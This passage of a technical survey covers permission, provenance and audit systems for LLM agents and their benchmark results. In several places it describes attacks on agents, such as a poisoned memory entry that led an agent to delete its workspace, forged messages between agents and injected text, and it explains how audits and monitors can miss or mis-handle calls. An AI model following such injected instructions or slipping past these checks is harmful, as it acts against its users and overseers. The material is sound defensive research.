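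This makes some changes easy. Removing the user from the sales group cuts every path that runs through that membership, however many records it covers. The user may still have access to a record by another path, such as a direct entry for that record.

Zanzibar also has to deal with outdated permissions. Suppose someone removes a colleague from a document's list of viewers and then adds confidential text. If a server checks an old copy of the list, the colleague can read the new text. Pang and colleagues call this the *new enemy problem*. To prevent it, Zanzibar issues a token containing the current time when someone saves new content, and the application stores the token with that version. Later checks must use permission data from a time

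T_check ≥ T_content.

This ensures that a check accounts for any removal made before the new text was saved. A check may briefly miss a removal made after the save, unless the application requires fresher data.

By 2019, Zanzibar held more than two trillion access control lists and handled millions of checks per second, 95% of them within 10 milliseconds, so following relations is practical at very large scale. OpenFGA is an open-source project with the same design, and its page *What is Google Zanzibar?* explains that the stored relations can also be used to list the objects a given user can reach. A harness could use this to show someone how much access a grant would give before they agree to it.

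The check still covers only the user's access to the object. An assistant that uses the user's account would pass it for every record the user can view, including records unrelated to the report. For an agent, the path also has to include the grant for the current task.

### What happened and who was responsible

Zanzibar's relations describe what people may do. For what they have done, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard vocabulary called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) divides the world into *entities*, which are things such as files and addresses, *activities*, which happen over time, and *agents*, which bear some responsibility. An agent in this sense can be a person, an organization or any running software, so the term is much broader than "LLM agent". These are the relations that matter most for the report task:

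| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity started using an entity | The address lookup used the company directory |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity | The lookup produced Alice's address |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came from another | Version 2 of the summary came from record 11 |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity, possibly under a plan | The assistant did the lookup under plan 1 |
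| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another | The reviewing agent acted for the assistant |
| `wasInvalidatedBy` | An activity ended an entity's availability | A change to the plan ended an approval |

`wasDerivedFrom` requires more than the first two relations together. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV leaves others to decide when a derivation has occurred. The distinction matters for model calls because a record can be in the prompt without affecting the answer.

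`actedOnBehalfOf` relations can form a chain, as when a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department. Everyone in the chain keeps some responsibility, but PROV does not specify how much, or what each was allowed to do.

Invalidation suits approvals. In one of W3C's examples, a two-for-one beer offer expires at the end of happy hour unless a customer redeems it first. Redeeming the offer uses it and invalidates it at the same moment. A harness could describe a single-use approval the same way, and the approval would stay in the history after it stopped being valid.

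### Linking a plan to its execution

PROV treats a plan as an entity, so a revised plan can have a `wasDerivedFrom` link to the one it replaced. PROV does not describe a plan's steps, but *Augmenting prov with plans in p-plan* (Garijo Verdejo, 2012) presents an extension that does. The extension's specification, *The Ontology for Provenance and Plans (P-Plan)*, links each step to its plan with `isStepOfPlan` and to the steps before it with `isPrecededBy`. The `correspondsToStep` relation links an activity to the step it carried out.

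With these links, a program can check the plan and the calls against each other. It can find calls that were not part of the plan, and planned steps that have no matching call and so did not happen, perhaps because of an error. In the report task, checking for missing steps would show that the assistant never saved a copy in the project folder. This could be a false alarm if the user dropped that step from a later version of the plan.

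The program therefore needs to know which version of the plan applied at the time. VisTrails, a scientific workflow system that researchers at the University of Utah introduced in the mid-2000s, handles this by storing every change to a workflow. Version n is the result of applying n changes, one after another, to an empty workflow ∅:

vₙ = xₙ(xₙ₋₁(… x₁(∅) …)).

In VisTrails, each change might add a step, delete one or alter a setting. If a scientist goes back to version 4 and edits it, the edit starts a new branch and the later versions remain, so the history forms a tree. To compare two versions, VisTrails can find their last common ancestor and list the changes on each branch.

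For an agent, the same method would show what has changed since the user last looked at the plan. Whether an earlier approval still holds also depends on what it covered, so the graph has to contain approvals as well as plans.

### The report task as fourteen triples

Suppose the user has let the reviewing agent see record 11 (approval 7) and has approved version 2 of the summary for Alice's address (approval 8). The assistant now requests the email. The harness could describe the situation as follows:

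```
 1  grant-5     issuedBy           user-117
 2  grant-5     allowsSendingTo    alice
 3  step-3      isStepOfPlan       plan-1
 4  summary-2   wasDerivedFrom     record-11
 5  summary-2   wasDerivedFrom     record-12
 6  call-27     used               directory
 7  address-22  wasGeneratedBy     call-27
 8  address-22  belongsTo          alice
 9  appr-7      covers             record-11
10  appr-8      covers             summary-2
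11  appr-8      covers             address-22
12  call-31     correspondsToStep  step-3
13  call-31     hasRecipient       address-22
14  call-31     hasBody            summary-2
```

Lines 4 to 7 use PROV's relations, and lines 3 and 12 use P-Plan's. The other relations are not standard, since neither vocabulary covers permissions. The harness adds lines 12 to 14 when the model requests the call, before any email goes out. For simplicity, the triples leave out which agent made each call.

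**May this call proceed?** In Datalog, the rule language that FORGE uses, the query could be

```
MayProceed(c) :-
  correspondsToStep(c, s), isStepOfPlan(s, plan-1),
  hasRecipient(c, r), belongsTo(r, p),
  issuedBy(g, user-117), allowsSendingTo(g, p),
  hasBody(c, b), covers(a, b), covers(a, r).
```

Each single letter stands for something the program must find in the graph. For `call-31`, it finds step 3 of the plan, Alice's address, Alice, grant 5, version 2 of the summary and approval 8. Every condition holds, so the email may go out. If the assistant tried to send version 3, no approval would cover the body and the query would fail.

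The letter `a` appears twice in the last line, so the same approval has to cover both the text and the address. This avoids the mistake in the support-ticket example, where a program combined the valid parts of two different approvals.

A mailing list that includes both Alice and Bob would still get past this query, because the program would find a match through Alice. A safer rule would also require that the address belong to nobody outside the grant.

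**Where did this recipient come from?** A program can answer this by following the links backwards:

```
Source(x, y) :- wasGeneratedBy(x, c), used(c, y).
```

For `address-22`, the query finds `call-27` and then the company directory. If the address had come from the project note, the query would return the note, and a policy could bar it as a source of recipients. The answer is reliable here because the lookup is ordinary code that reads only the directory. If a model had read both the directory and the note before writing the address, the query would return both, and the links would not show which one supplied the address.

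**Which approvals lapse if the plan changes?** Suppose the user asks the assistant to remove customer names, which appear only in record 12. Plan 2 replaces that record with a copy that has no names, so the harness marks `record-12` as changed and runs three rules:

```
Affected(x) :- Changed(x).
Affected(x) :- wasDerivedFrom(x, y), Affected(y).
Lapses(a)   :- covers(a, x), Affected(x).
```

The summary derives from record 12 (line 5), and approval 8 covers the summary (line 10), so approval 8 lapses. Approval 7 covers only record 11 and remains valid. The harness can run this query before it adopts plan 2 and warn the user that the email will need a new approval. If plan 2 only read the same records in a different order, no approval would lapse and the harness would not have to ask for a new one. After adopting plan 2, the harness would record that approval 8 is invalid, and the first query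 would have to exclude invalid approvals and refer to plan 2.

A missing triple has opposite effects on the first and third queries. Without line 10, the first query would find no approval and the harness would block a legitimate email, which the user would soon notice. Without line 5, the third query would leave approval 8 in force after the user had asked for the names to be removed. Missing facts about the outside world can also leave an approval in force when it shouldn't be. The graph doesn't include Alice's job at the partner organization, so her departure would not affect any approval.

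Line 5 is also one of the harder lines to get right, because a model wrote the summary. If the harness treats the summary as derived from every record in the prompt, approvals will lapse more often than necessary, much as labels spread too far in information-flow control.

### Provenance graphs for LLM agents

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts, responses and models, including settings such as temperature. A tool run has a `wasInformedBy` link to each model call it depended on. Developers mark a tool with one line of code and wrap the model, and the software records these links while the agent works.

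Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, another program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. The choice for one layer is an input to the next, so a bad decision can affect the rest of the print. Five example queries follow the links in both directions. One traces a faulty decision back to the prompt, the scores and the original sensor data, then finds the later layers it may have affected.

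The demonstration shows that the graph can hold the necessary links, but Souza and colleagues did not measure how often the queries found the true cause or how much the recording slowed the workflow. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was also still under development. One query is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's response, which may not accurately explain the model's choice. PROV-AGENT also has no types for grants or approvals, so it could help with our second query but not the other two.

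Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, add policy decisions to a similar graph for a coding agent. When a policy blocks a command, the graph records the policy and the reason. Ready-made queries show what the agent did, why a command was blocked and which later actions involved the same file. Median query times ranged from 13 to 31 milliseconds. Aryan and Ekaputra tested the system on 15 runs of one small bug-fixing task. They leave for later studies whether the explanations are accurate and useful to developers.

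Their example also shows that two graphs can use the same term to mean different things. In PROV, `wasInformedBy` means that one activity used something another had produced. Aryan and Ekaputra use it to link each action to the one immediately before it, whether or not any information passed between the two. A program that combined their graph with one from PROV-AGENT could wrongly treat one action as having influenced the next.

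### Agent-BOM: a graph for security audits

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to an agent's behaviour in a system called Agent-BOM, which uses a two-layer graph. One layer contains persistent parts such as models, tools, prompts and long-term memory. The other records what happens during a run, with separate nodes for goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Links show, for example, that an action called a tool or that one agent sent a message to another. Attributes record details such as a source's trust level and whether the user confirmed an action.

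An audit rule has four parts: a place to start, a path to follow backwards, a path to follow forwards and the conditions for reporting a violation. In one test, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, which the agent saved in its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved this rule and ran the command. The audit started from the deletion and followed the links back through the memory to the attacker's original message, which a log of the later session alone would not have contained. It also confirmed that the files were gone.

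Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four attack scenarios in the open-source agent OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model. The scenarios were the poisoned memory, a malicious add-on, a forged message between agents, and an agent that passed on false authority to send email. Together they covered all ten categories in a list of agent risks from the security organization OWASP. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four attacks. However, its audit rules were written for the same ten categories, and Li and colleagues did not report results on harmless runs, so the tests do not show how often it would miss an unfamiliar attack or raise false alarms.

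The comparison with other approaches is weaker still, because it rests on Li and colleagues' own judgements of what each kind of record can represent. They rated nine families of methods, such as logging and general provenance, on six audit questions. Agent-BOM got full marks on all six, and no other family got full marks on more than two. They did not run competing systems on the four attacks.

Some audit conditions also require more than finding a path through the graph. For example, under the rule for a hijacked goal, someone or something must judge whether the agent's goal has departed from the user's request. Agent-BOM stores confirmation as an attribute of an action, so finding out which approvals lapse would also require links from each confirmation to the versions and facts it covered.

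### Deriving roles and rules from an ontology

In all of these graphs, someone has to decide which things and relations to include. An *ontology* makes these decisions explicit, as a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations among them and the rules they obey. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, uses one to design a whole system of agents, called Agentic Redux:

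1. A human expert describes the domain with Basic Formal Ontology, a general template for things, processes and roles.
2. An LLM lists what information each process reads or writes, which Sterling calls its *footprint*.
3. The LLM groups processes with similar footprints into roles. An agent or a person fills each role and sees only the information that the role needs.
4. The LLM turns the ontology's policy rules and the preconditions of its processes into *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold.
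5. When the system runs, agents propose changes to the shared information. A central program, the *meta-agent*, accepts a change only if every invariant would still hold, and it logs each decision with the reason.

If F(p) is the footprint of process p, a role r that performs the processes P(r) has the footprint

F(r) = ⋃ F(p), for all p in P(r).

Some invariants involve information that no single role can see. An invariant i is of this kind if

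F(i) ⊄ F(r) for every role r.

One of Sterling's examples concerns drug tests covered by Arizona's public health insurance. A patient who has had no positive result for more than 90 days can have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit changes to one every seven days. Suppose a patient under the first limit has a detailed test on 23 March, and a quick test on 26 March detects opioids. A laboratory agent might order a second detailed test that same day, and a billing agent that still has the old status would treat it as covered. The meta-agent has both the new status and the record of the earlier test, so it rejects the order.

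Sterling's main theorem states that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every later state the system can reach, even if the agents hallucinate or obey an attacker. A second theorem guarantees exactly one permanent log entry for each decision. An LLM wrote about 90% of the proof appendix, and Sterling found errors in earlier drafts of some proofs.

The proofs assume that every change to the shared information goes through the meta-agent, that code can check each invariant using that information alone, and that the harness records outside events correctly. For example, if Alice had left the partner organization but the harness still listed her as working there, the meta-agent could approve the email without breaking any invariant.

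The theorems also do not establish that the invariants express the real policy. Sterling has the LLM derive the invariants because, according to the benchmarks the paper cites, LLMs are worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning over existing ones. The paper recommends that an expert go through the patient's or document's whole life cycle and look for forbidden changes that no invariant would prevent. Sterling has derived agents this way for seven domains, but does not report how often the LLM left out a rule.

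In Agentic Redux, an agent can use tools while it is deciding what to propose, and the meta-agent checks only the proposal. If the assistant could call `send_email` at that stage, it could send the summary before the check. To prevent this, the developer would have to make acceptance of the proposal trigger the email and give the assistant no other way to send it.

The system can also refer a decision to a person, who has the authority to override the invariants. The guarantee then holds only if the person's decisions also satisfy the invariants. The proofs for this version assume that all other work stops until the person decides, so the facts cannot change in the meantime. Stopping work is reasonable when a doctor has to respond to a relapse, but would be inconvenient for an office assistant whose user might not reply until the next day.

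## Updating permissions when the user changes an instruction

Users often change one part of an instruction and want the rest to stay as it was. Suppose a user has approved flights for two passengers and then moves one passenger to Saturday. The agent must not book that passenger's old flight, but it shouldn't have to ask about the other passenger again. The harness has to work out which permissions are still valid, what to ask the user, and whether anything else changes before the call runs.

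Models do not handle such revisions reliably on their own. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks, given either in one message or through a dialogue in which the user replaced and withdrew requirements. The models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when given one message, but only 18–26% in the dialogues with the most revisions. Length alone explains little of this drop, since an equally long dialogue without revisions reduced the average score only from 0.778 to 0.734. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements, without any conclusions drawn from withdrawn ones, raised the score on revised dialogues from 0.367 to 0.467. Even a perfect list raised it only to 0.549, so a permission check can't assume that the model has understood the revision.

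The harness also has to record where each permission came from, because a list of current permissions is not enough for the check. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export when the organization withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it can go ahead if the organization had also granted it directly. Before the withdrawal, the list of who may do what is identical in both situations. The paper proves that among N people or agents below the owner, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different histories can produce the same list and still require different decisions later. Distinguishing that many histories takes only N(N−1)/2 bits of storage, or 45 bits for ten agents.

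### Authority, evidence and consequences

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose a graph (ACG) that stores these dependencies and changes with the task. It has three kinds of node:

- An *authority* node holds something the user has authorized, such as a travel date or a price limit.
- An *evidence* node holds a fact from a source the developer trusts, such as the airline's current quote.
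- A *derived* node holds a value or consequence that code computes from other nodes, such as the payment for a booking.

An arrow from u to v means that v depends on u, which makes u a *parent* of v. The arrows never form a loop. Each node stores its value, its version number, whether the value is current (avail), whether the user has authorized it (auth), and the versions of the parents it used. Avail and auth are separate because a $120 quote can be current even if the user has never agreed to pay $120.

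A derived node is current only if all its parents are current and their versions match the ones it used. The developer also gives it one of three rules for receiving authority:

| Rule | auth(v) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit | avail(v) · ∏ auth(u) | The date in the booking is the date the user chose |
| Bounded | avail(v) · b(v) · ∏ auth(u) | An $80 payment is within the user's $100 limit |
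| Confirm | avail(v) · q(v) | Paying a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate loses $152 |

The product covers the parents whose authority v needs. It excludes evidence nodes because facts are not a source of permission. b(v) is 1 if the stated limit holds, and q(v) is 1 if the user has approved this exact version of the consequence. Confirm is useful for effects that don't appear in the call. For example, the booking call's arguments include the certificate and the flight, but not the lost $152.

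Six operations can change the graph:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Commit | Adds authority for stated arguments or a limit |
| Group | Records several actions that the user approved together, with their shared and individual details |
| Revise | Replaces part of the existing authority |
| Revoke | Withdraws authority |
| Observe | Adds or refreshes evidence |
| Confirm | Approves the displayed action and its consequences at their current versions |

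Only a trusted source can produce an Observe operation, and only an authenticated response from the user can produce the other five operations. The agent can propose a booking, but proposing it adds no authority.

### A fare that rises from $80 to $120

Suppose the user has approved a Friday flight for passengers A and B, setting the date and a $100 limit separately for each passenger. Both quotes are $80. The user then moves B to Saturday, when the flight costs $120.

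1. The user's message produces a Revise operation, which gives B's date a new value and version.
2. The harness finds everything the change affects. If Δ is the set of nodes that changed directly, the affected set is I = Δ ∪ descendants(Δ). B's old flight is in this set, so it lapses.
3. The agent looks up the Saturday flight, and an Observe operation records the new quote.
4. The harness recomputes B's payment. The $120 figure is current, so avail is 1, but it exceeds the limit, so b and auth are both 0.

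| Node | Kind | Before | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's date | Authority | Friday | Saturday |
| B's flight | Derived | Friday flight | Saturday flight |
| B's quote | Evidence | $80 | $120 |
| B's price limit | Authority | $100 | $100, still valid |
| B's payment | Derived | $80, authorized | $120, current but not authorized |
| All of A's nodes | All three kinds | A's booking authorized | Unchanged |

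Changing B's date doesn't affect A's booking because no arrow leads from that date to any of A's nodes. This depends on how the harness recorded the original approval. If the user had approved the bookings as a group with one shared date, changing that date would affect both passengers.

The harness now shows the user the proposed booking, the $120 quote and the $20 excess, with an option to raise the limit for B's booking only. If the user agrees, a Revise operation sets B's limit to $120 and leaves A's at $100, and the harness checks the same booking again. The user can raise this limit because the user set it. If the airline's rules prohibited the change, the user's approval could not override them.

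Version numbers also matter when a value changes and then changes back. If the quote goes from $80 to $120 and returns to $80 before payment, the harness recomputes the bounded payment and needs no new approval. But if a consequence needs confirmation, the harness would have to ask for it again, because the evidence behind it has a new version. This is safer, although the user may wonder why the same question has come up twice.

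### Asking only for what is missing

For each proposed call, the harness collects the reasons to reject it (R) and the missing facts or approvals (M). It then makes one of three decisions:

- If R is not empty, it blocks the call.
- If R is empty but M is not, it tries to obtain what is missing.
- If both are empty, it authorizes the call, subject to a final check.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to cancel an $80 order. The harness needs the order's owner, status and payment record, which it can look up itself. If the order is no longer pending, the harness blocks the cancellation. Otherwise, it asks the customer to confirm the cancellation and the $80 refund to the original card.

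Some missing items follow from others, so asking about all of them would be repetitive. Suppose B's date, the itinerary for that date, the booking details and approval of the $152 loss are all missing. If the itinerary and the booking details only inherit their authority from the date, the user needs to supply only the date and the approval of the loss. In general, the harness requests

F = {m ∈ M : no m′ ∈ M has m′ ≺ m},

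where m′ ≺ m means that m depends on m′ through Inherit rules alone. Wang and colleagues prove that F is the unique smallest subset from which every other missing item follows in this sense. The proof covers only what is missing at that moment. Once the user has chosen a date, the fare may turn out to exceed the limit, and the harness will have to ask again.

ACG always keeps the agent's proposed call and looks for the missing authority. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can instead search for a similar call that the policy already allows and that preserves the user's intent. This could avoid a question to the user, but the program would need to know which details the user cares about to judge whether, for example, a cheaper flight on another day is a good substitute.

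### The version check before execution

Time can pass between the decision and the call. When the harness authorizes a call, it records a set π of every node it relied on and that node's version. Just before the call runs, it requires that

avail(v) = 1 and version(v) = n, for every pair (v, n) in π.

The harness also rechecks the authority, the business rules and the limits of any group approval. If anything has changed, it holds the call back and decides again whether to allow it. Otherwise, it deducts one use from the approval and runs the original call, so a retry cannot reuse an approval that has no uses left.

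One recorded airline task shows why new facts must not be treated as new permission. A customer wanted a nonstop flight, but the basic economy ticket did not allow the change. The agent first proposed a cabin upgrade for $396, and the customer confirmed it. The updated reservation made the flight change possible but did not authorize it, so the harness asked for a second confirmation, for the new flight and a $510 refund. The same model without ACG ended the conversation without making either change.

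The user may also revise an instruction while the model is still producing output for the old one. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have the model's server give each version of the task its own permission to publish output. A revision immediately ends the old version's permission, but the server keeps any computation that is still useful.

Even with these measures, a gap remains between the harness's last check and the change at the airline or shop. To close it, the outside service must authorize the change at commit time.

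### Tests on airline and retail tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ACG on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the same tasks Palumbo and colleagues used for FORGE. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.6-Flash each attempted every task once, while a separate copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulated the customer. Two GPT-5.6-Sol reviewers judged whether each *write* (a call that changes something, such as a booking or an order) followed the policy and had adequate authorization. A person settled their disagreements.

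The tests compared ACG with three other systems and with an agent that had only the policy in its prompt. Rules in *AgentSpec* (2025) combine a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a large payment. ToolGuard, which Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, introduced, uses a model to turn a company's policy document into checking code for each tool. The third system is Progent. The table adds up the six combinations of model and domain, for a total of 492 runs per system:

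| System | Runs with an unsafe write | Tasks completed | Completed without an unsafe write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 75 | 366 | 336 |
| AgentSpec | 41 | 361 | 353 |
| ToolGuard | 43 | 312 | 294 |
| Progent | 45 | 291 | 270 |
| ACG | 8 | 379 | 378 |

ACG had the fewest unsafe runs, or tied for the fewest, in all six combinations. Nearly all of its extra completed tasks were in the airline domain, where the total rose from 97 to 109 of 150. In retail, the total rose from 269 to 270 of 342.

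With DeepSeek on retail tasks, ACG completed 85.1%, compared with 87.7% for the prompt alone and 86.8% for AgentSpec. It also did worse than both on tasks completed without an unsafe write. Without any added system, DeepSeek made unsafe writes in only 3 of these 114 tasks, so ACG had little to improve. ACG completed only three fewer tasks than the prompt alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance because each task ran once. Palumbo and colleagues ran each task four times, which makes their averages more reliable.

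The comparison also favours ACG because its developers wrote the rules for these two domains by hand, while ToolGuard and Progent rely on models to write theirs. In Zwerdling and colleagues' evaluation, the code from the fully automatic process passed an average of 75% of 61 hand-written tests. ACG's lead over ToolGuard and Progent may therefore reflect better rules as well as the graph. AgentSpec is a fairer comparison because Wang and colleagues implemented it with fixed checks and confirmation of the exact action. It still had 41 unsafe runs.

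The reviewers did not know which system had produced each write, but they read the preceding dialogue. ACG's confirmation messages have a distinctive format, so the reviewers could probably have recognized some of its runs. The eight unsafe runs suggest that the hand-written rules also missed something, unless the reviewers misjudged those writes.

### Removing parts of the system

Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of ACG on the airline tasks. These totals cover 150 runs for each version:

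| Version | Runs with an unsafe write | Completed without an unsafe write |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 49 | 80 |
| Checks only; authority reset between actions | 19 | 95 |
| Checks and requests for missing items; authority reset between actions | 14 | 103 |
| Any change cancels all authority; asks for everything missing | 18 | 97 |
| Any change cancels all authority; asks for the smallest set | 21 | 98 |
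| Only affected authority lapses; asks for everything missing | 16 | 98 |
| No separate approval of consequences | 18 | 100 |
| Individual grants instead of groups | 18 | 100 |
| Full ACG | 6 | 108 |

Checking each write accounts for most of the improvement in safety. The effect of selective updates is harder to interpret. Versions that cancelled too much authority had three times as many unsafe runs as full ACG, even though cancelling too much should lead to extra questions rather than unsafe writes. Different questions can change how a conversation goes, and chance may explain part of the gap.

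ClosureBench, a second test by Wang and colleagues, removes this uncertainty by using fixed rules instead of a language model. It starts from writes recorded in the DeepSeek runs and adds artificial dependencies and changes around them. The eight kinds of change include a withdrawn approval, a change to a source that several items share, evidence that changes and then returns to its original value, and no change. The main results cover 936 cases built from 13 writes. Each method could get answers to a limited number of missing items. A case counted as correct if the method reached the right outcome without an unsafe write.

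| Method | Unsafe cases, up to 4 answers | Correct, up to 4 answers | Correct, up to 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old approval | 702 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Start again for every action | 0 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Cancel all authority after a change | 0 | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Keep unaffected authority, but ask for everything missing | 0 | 69.4% | 91.7% |
| Skip approval of consequences | 351 | 58.3% | 62.5% |
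| ACG | 0 | 91.7% | 100% |

Here, cancelling all authority was safe but used up the available answers on unnecessary questions. This is the clearest evidence for selective updates, and it suggests that their main benefit is fewer questions, with no loss of safety. The 702 unsafe cases do not measure how often stale approvals cause harm in practice, because they are exactly six eighths of the 936 cases, the same share that had changes an old approval would miss. The remaining cases were safe because either nothing had changed or the change was a false business condition, which the method could handle because it still checked business rules.

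### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs show that every check ends in exactly one of the three decisions, that any call the harness authorizes meets every requirement in the developer's specification at the versions checked, and that an update leaves every node outside the affected set unchanged. These results assume that the specification, the evidence and the link between the user's reply and the displayed action are trustworthy. They do not guarantee that the conversation will end or take the fewest possible turns, or that the harness can undo an action after the user withdraws permission.

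An unchanged action keeps its authorization only if its remaining number of uses also stays the same, because actions can compete for a shared allowance. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a task that may delete file B once and file A once, with the permission for B listed first. Suppose the first permission is widened to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up that permission, and the remaining one does not cover B. The agent can no longer finish the task, but it can delete A a second time. A change that only adds permission can therefore break one action and allow another that nobody intended. Shivakumar and colleagues' checker tests for the first problem. In a set of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved the intended workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Safety requires a separate check, since raising a limit on emails from one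 to two breaks no workflow but allows a second email.

### Specifications, evidence and users

For each tool, a developer must specify its effects, the facts those effects depend on, the business rules and how authority passes to each consequence. If the specification for a booking leaves out the loss on a certificate, the harness will never prompt the user about it. Software can check for some mistakes. For example, *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules stored as data and checks, before deployment, that they can work with the available tools, but a rule can pass this check and still misstate the policy.

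ACG also requires fixed code to compute every derived value. This works for refunds and fares, but not for a summary written by a model, because the harness cannot determine with certainty which records the summary depends on.

If the airline's system returns the wrong fare, ACG will give it a version number and treat it as current. A trusted source can also contain text written by outsiders, so the developer has to decide which services to trust and which of their fields.

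Tests with simulated customers may overstate how smoothly the questions go. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from the older τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were more cooperative and gave more information at once. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that switching simulators changed the success rate on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points. ACG's overall gain in completed tasks was smaller than that, at under 3 points. Its reduction in unsafe runs is less likely to be an artefact, because it was much larger and every system faced the same simulator.

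ACG accepts only the exact reply "CONFIRM" as approval. A simulated customer can easily follow this rule, but a real customer who writes "yes, that's fine" would have to answer again. Others might type "CONFIRM" without reading the details; many of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues measured how much text the agent processed, but not how often customers had to confirm or how well they understood what they were confirming.

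Airline and retail tasks also suit this approach unusually well, because they have written policies, structured records and consequences that code can calculate. Wang and colleagues did not test the telecom domain introduced in *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), where the customer also uses tools and could change the facts behind an approval while the agent is still working.

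## Checking tool calls against an explicit plan or action model

ACG relies on developers to specify each tool's effects and limits in advance, which suits an airline with written procedures. A general assistant, however, receives requests that no developer has foreseen. Several systems from 2026 therefore use a model to write down what a task needs, or what each kind of action depends on, and compare every call with that description. It is hard to let the description change during the task without letting injected text change it too.

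### The intent graph audit

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a model turn the user's request into a small plan before the agent reads anything. The model sees the request, the system message and the tool catalog, but no tool outputs, so injected text can't enlarge the plan. The plan is a graph

G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R).

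V is a set of goals, and an edge in E from u to v means v cannot start until u is satisfied. Λ(v) is the set of tools that may serve goal v. Π(v), called the *scope*, is a test that a tool call's arguments must pass. R(v) indicates whether the agent may repeat the goal.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to read record 11, email a summary to alice@partner.example and then archive the record. The plan could be:

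| Goal | Tool | Scope | Opens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | `read_record` | id == 11 | The task starts |
| Send | `send_email` | to == alice@partner.example | Read |
| Archive | `archive_record` | id == 11 | Send |

For each call, ordinary code then does the following:

1. It finds the open goals, meaning those whose prerequisites are satisfied, and keeps the ones that allow the requested tool. If there are none, it blocks the call.
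2. It tests the arguments against the scope of each remaining goal. If they fit none of them, it flags the call and stops.
3. It works out which goals the call would unlock and blocks the call if they look too dangerous, such as a goal that gives administrator access.
4. It compares the call's text with the text of calls that failed one of the first three checks in the last 30 seconds. Any overlap makes the call *tainted*.
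5. It marks the goal as satisfied. It then flags the call if it is tainted, and allows it otherwise.

The assistant might make these calls in quick succession:

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_record(11)` | Allow | Read is open, and the call unlocks only Send |
| `delete_file(...)` | Block | No goal uses this tool |
| `send_email` to Bob | Flag | Bob's address is out of scope |
| `send_email` to Alice, with the same text | Flag | The text matches the rejected email to Bob |
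| `archive_record(11)` | Allow | The graph shows Send as satisfied |

The last verdict is a mistake if the harness holds back flagged calls, because Alice has not received anything. The error occurs because step 5 marks the goal as satisfied before it returns the flag. The email to Bob does not cause this error because the code stops at step 2. A developer could avoid the problem by marking a goal as satisfied only after its call has run. The audit also treats every goal as repeatable by default, so it would not stop the assistant from emailing Alice twice.

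Shavit tested the audit by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks held out from development. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the audit would have missed its first harmful step, and a harmless task counts as flagged if any of its calls was flagged or blocked.

| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
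| No audit | 45.7% | – | – |
| List of tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and scopes | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit, with order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and scopes, private reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Full audit, private reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Enforcing the order of the goals prevents few additional attacks and almost doubles the share of harmless tasks in which a call is blocked. The check on what a call would unlock never stopped a malicious call.

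Exempting tools that only read the user's own mail, calendar or files removed many false alarms without letting more attacks through, because the harm came from a later step. But fetching a web page can itself send private data to an outsider in the address. When Shavit also exempted that tool, the share of attacks that succeeded against the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

A second model, the *guardian*, can excuse flagged calls. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool outputs. When private reads were exempt, it excused 22–25% of the harmless calls that were still flagged and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds, compared with a few microseconds for the audit itself.

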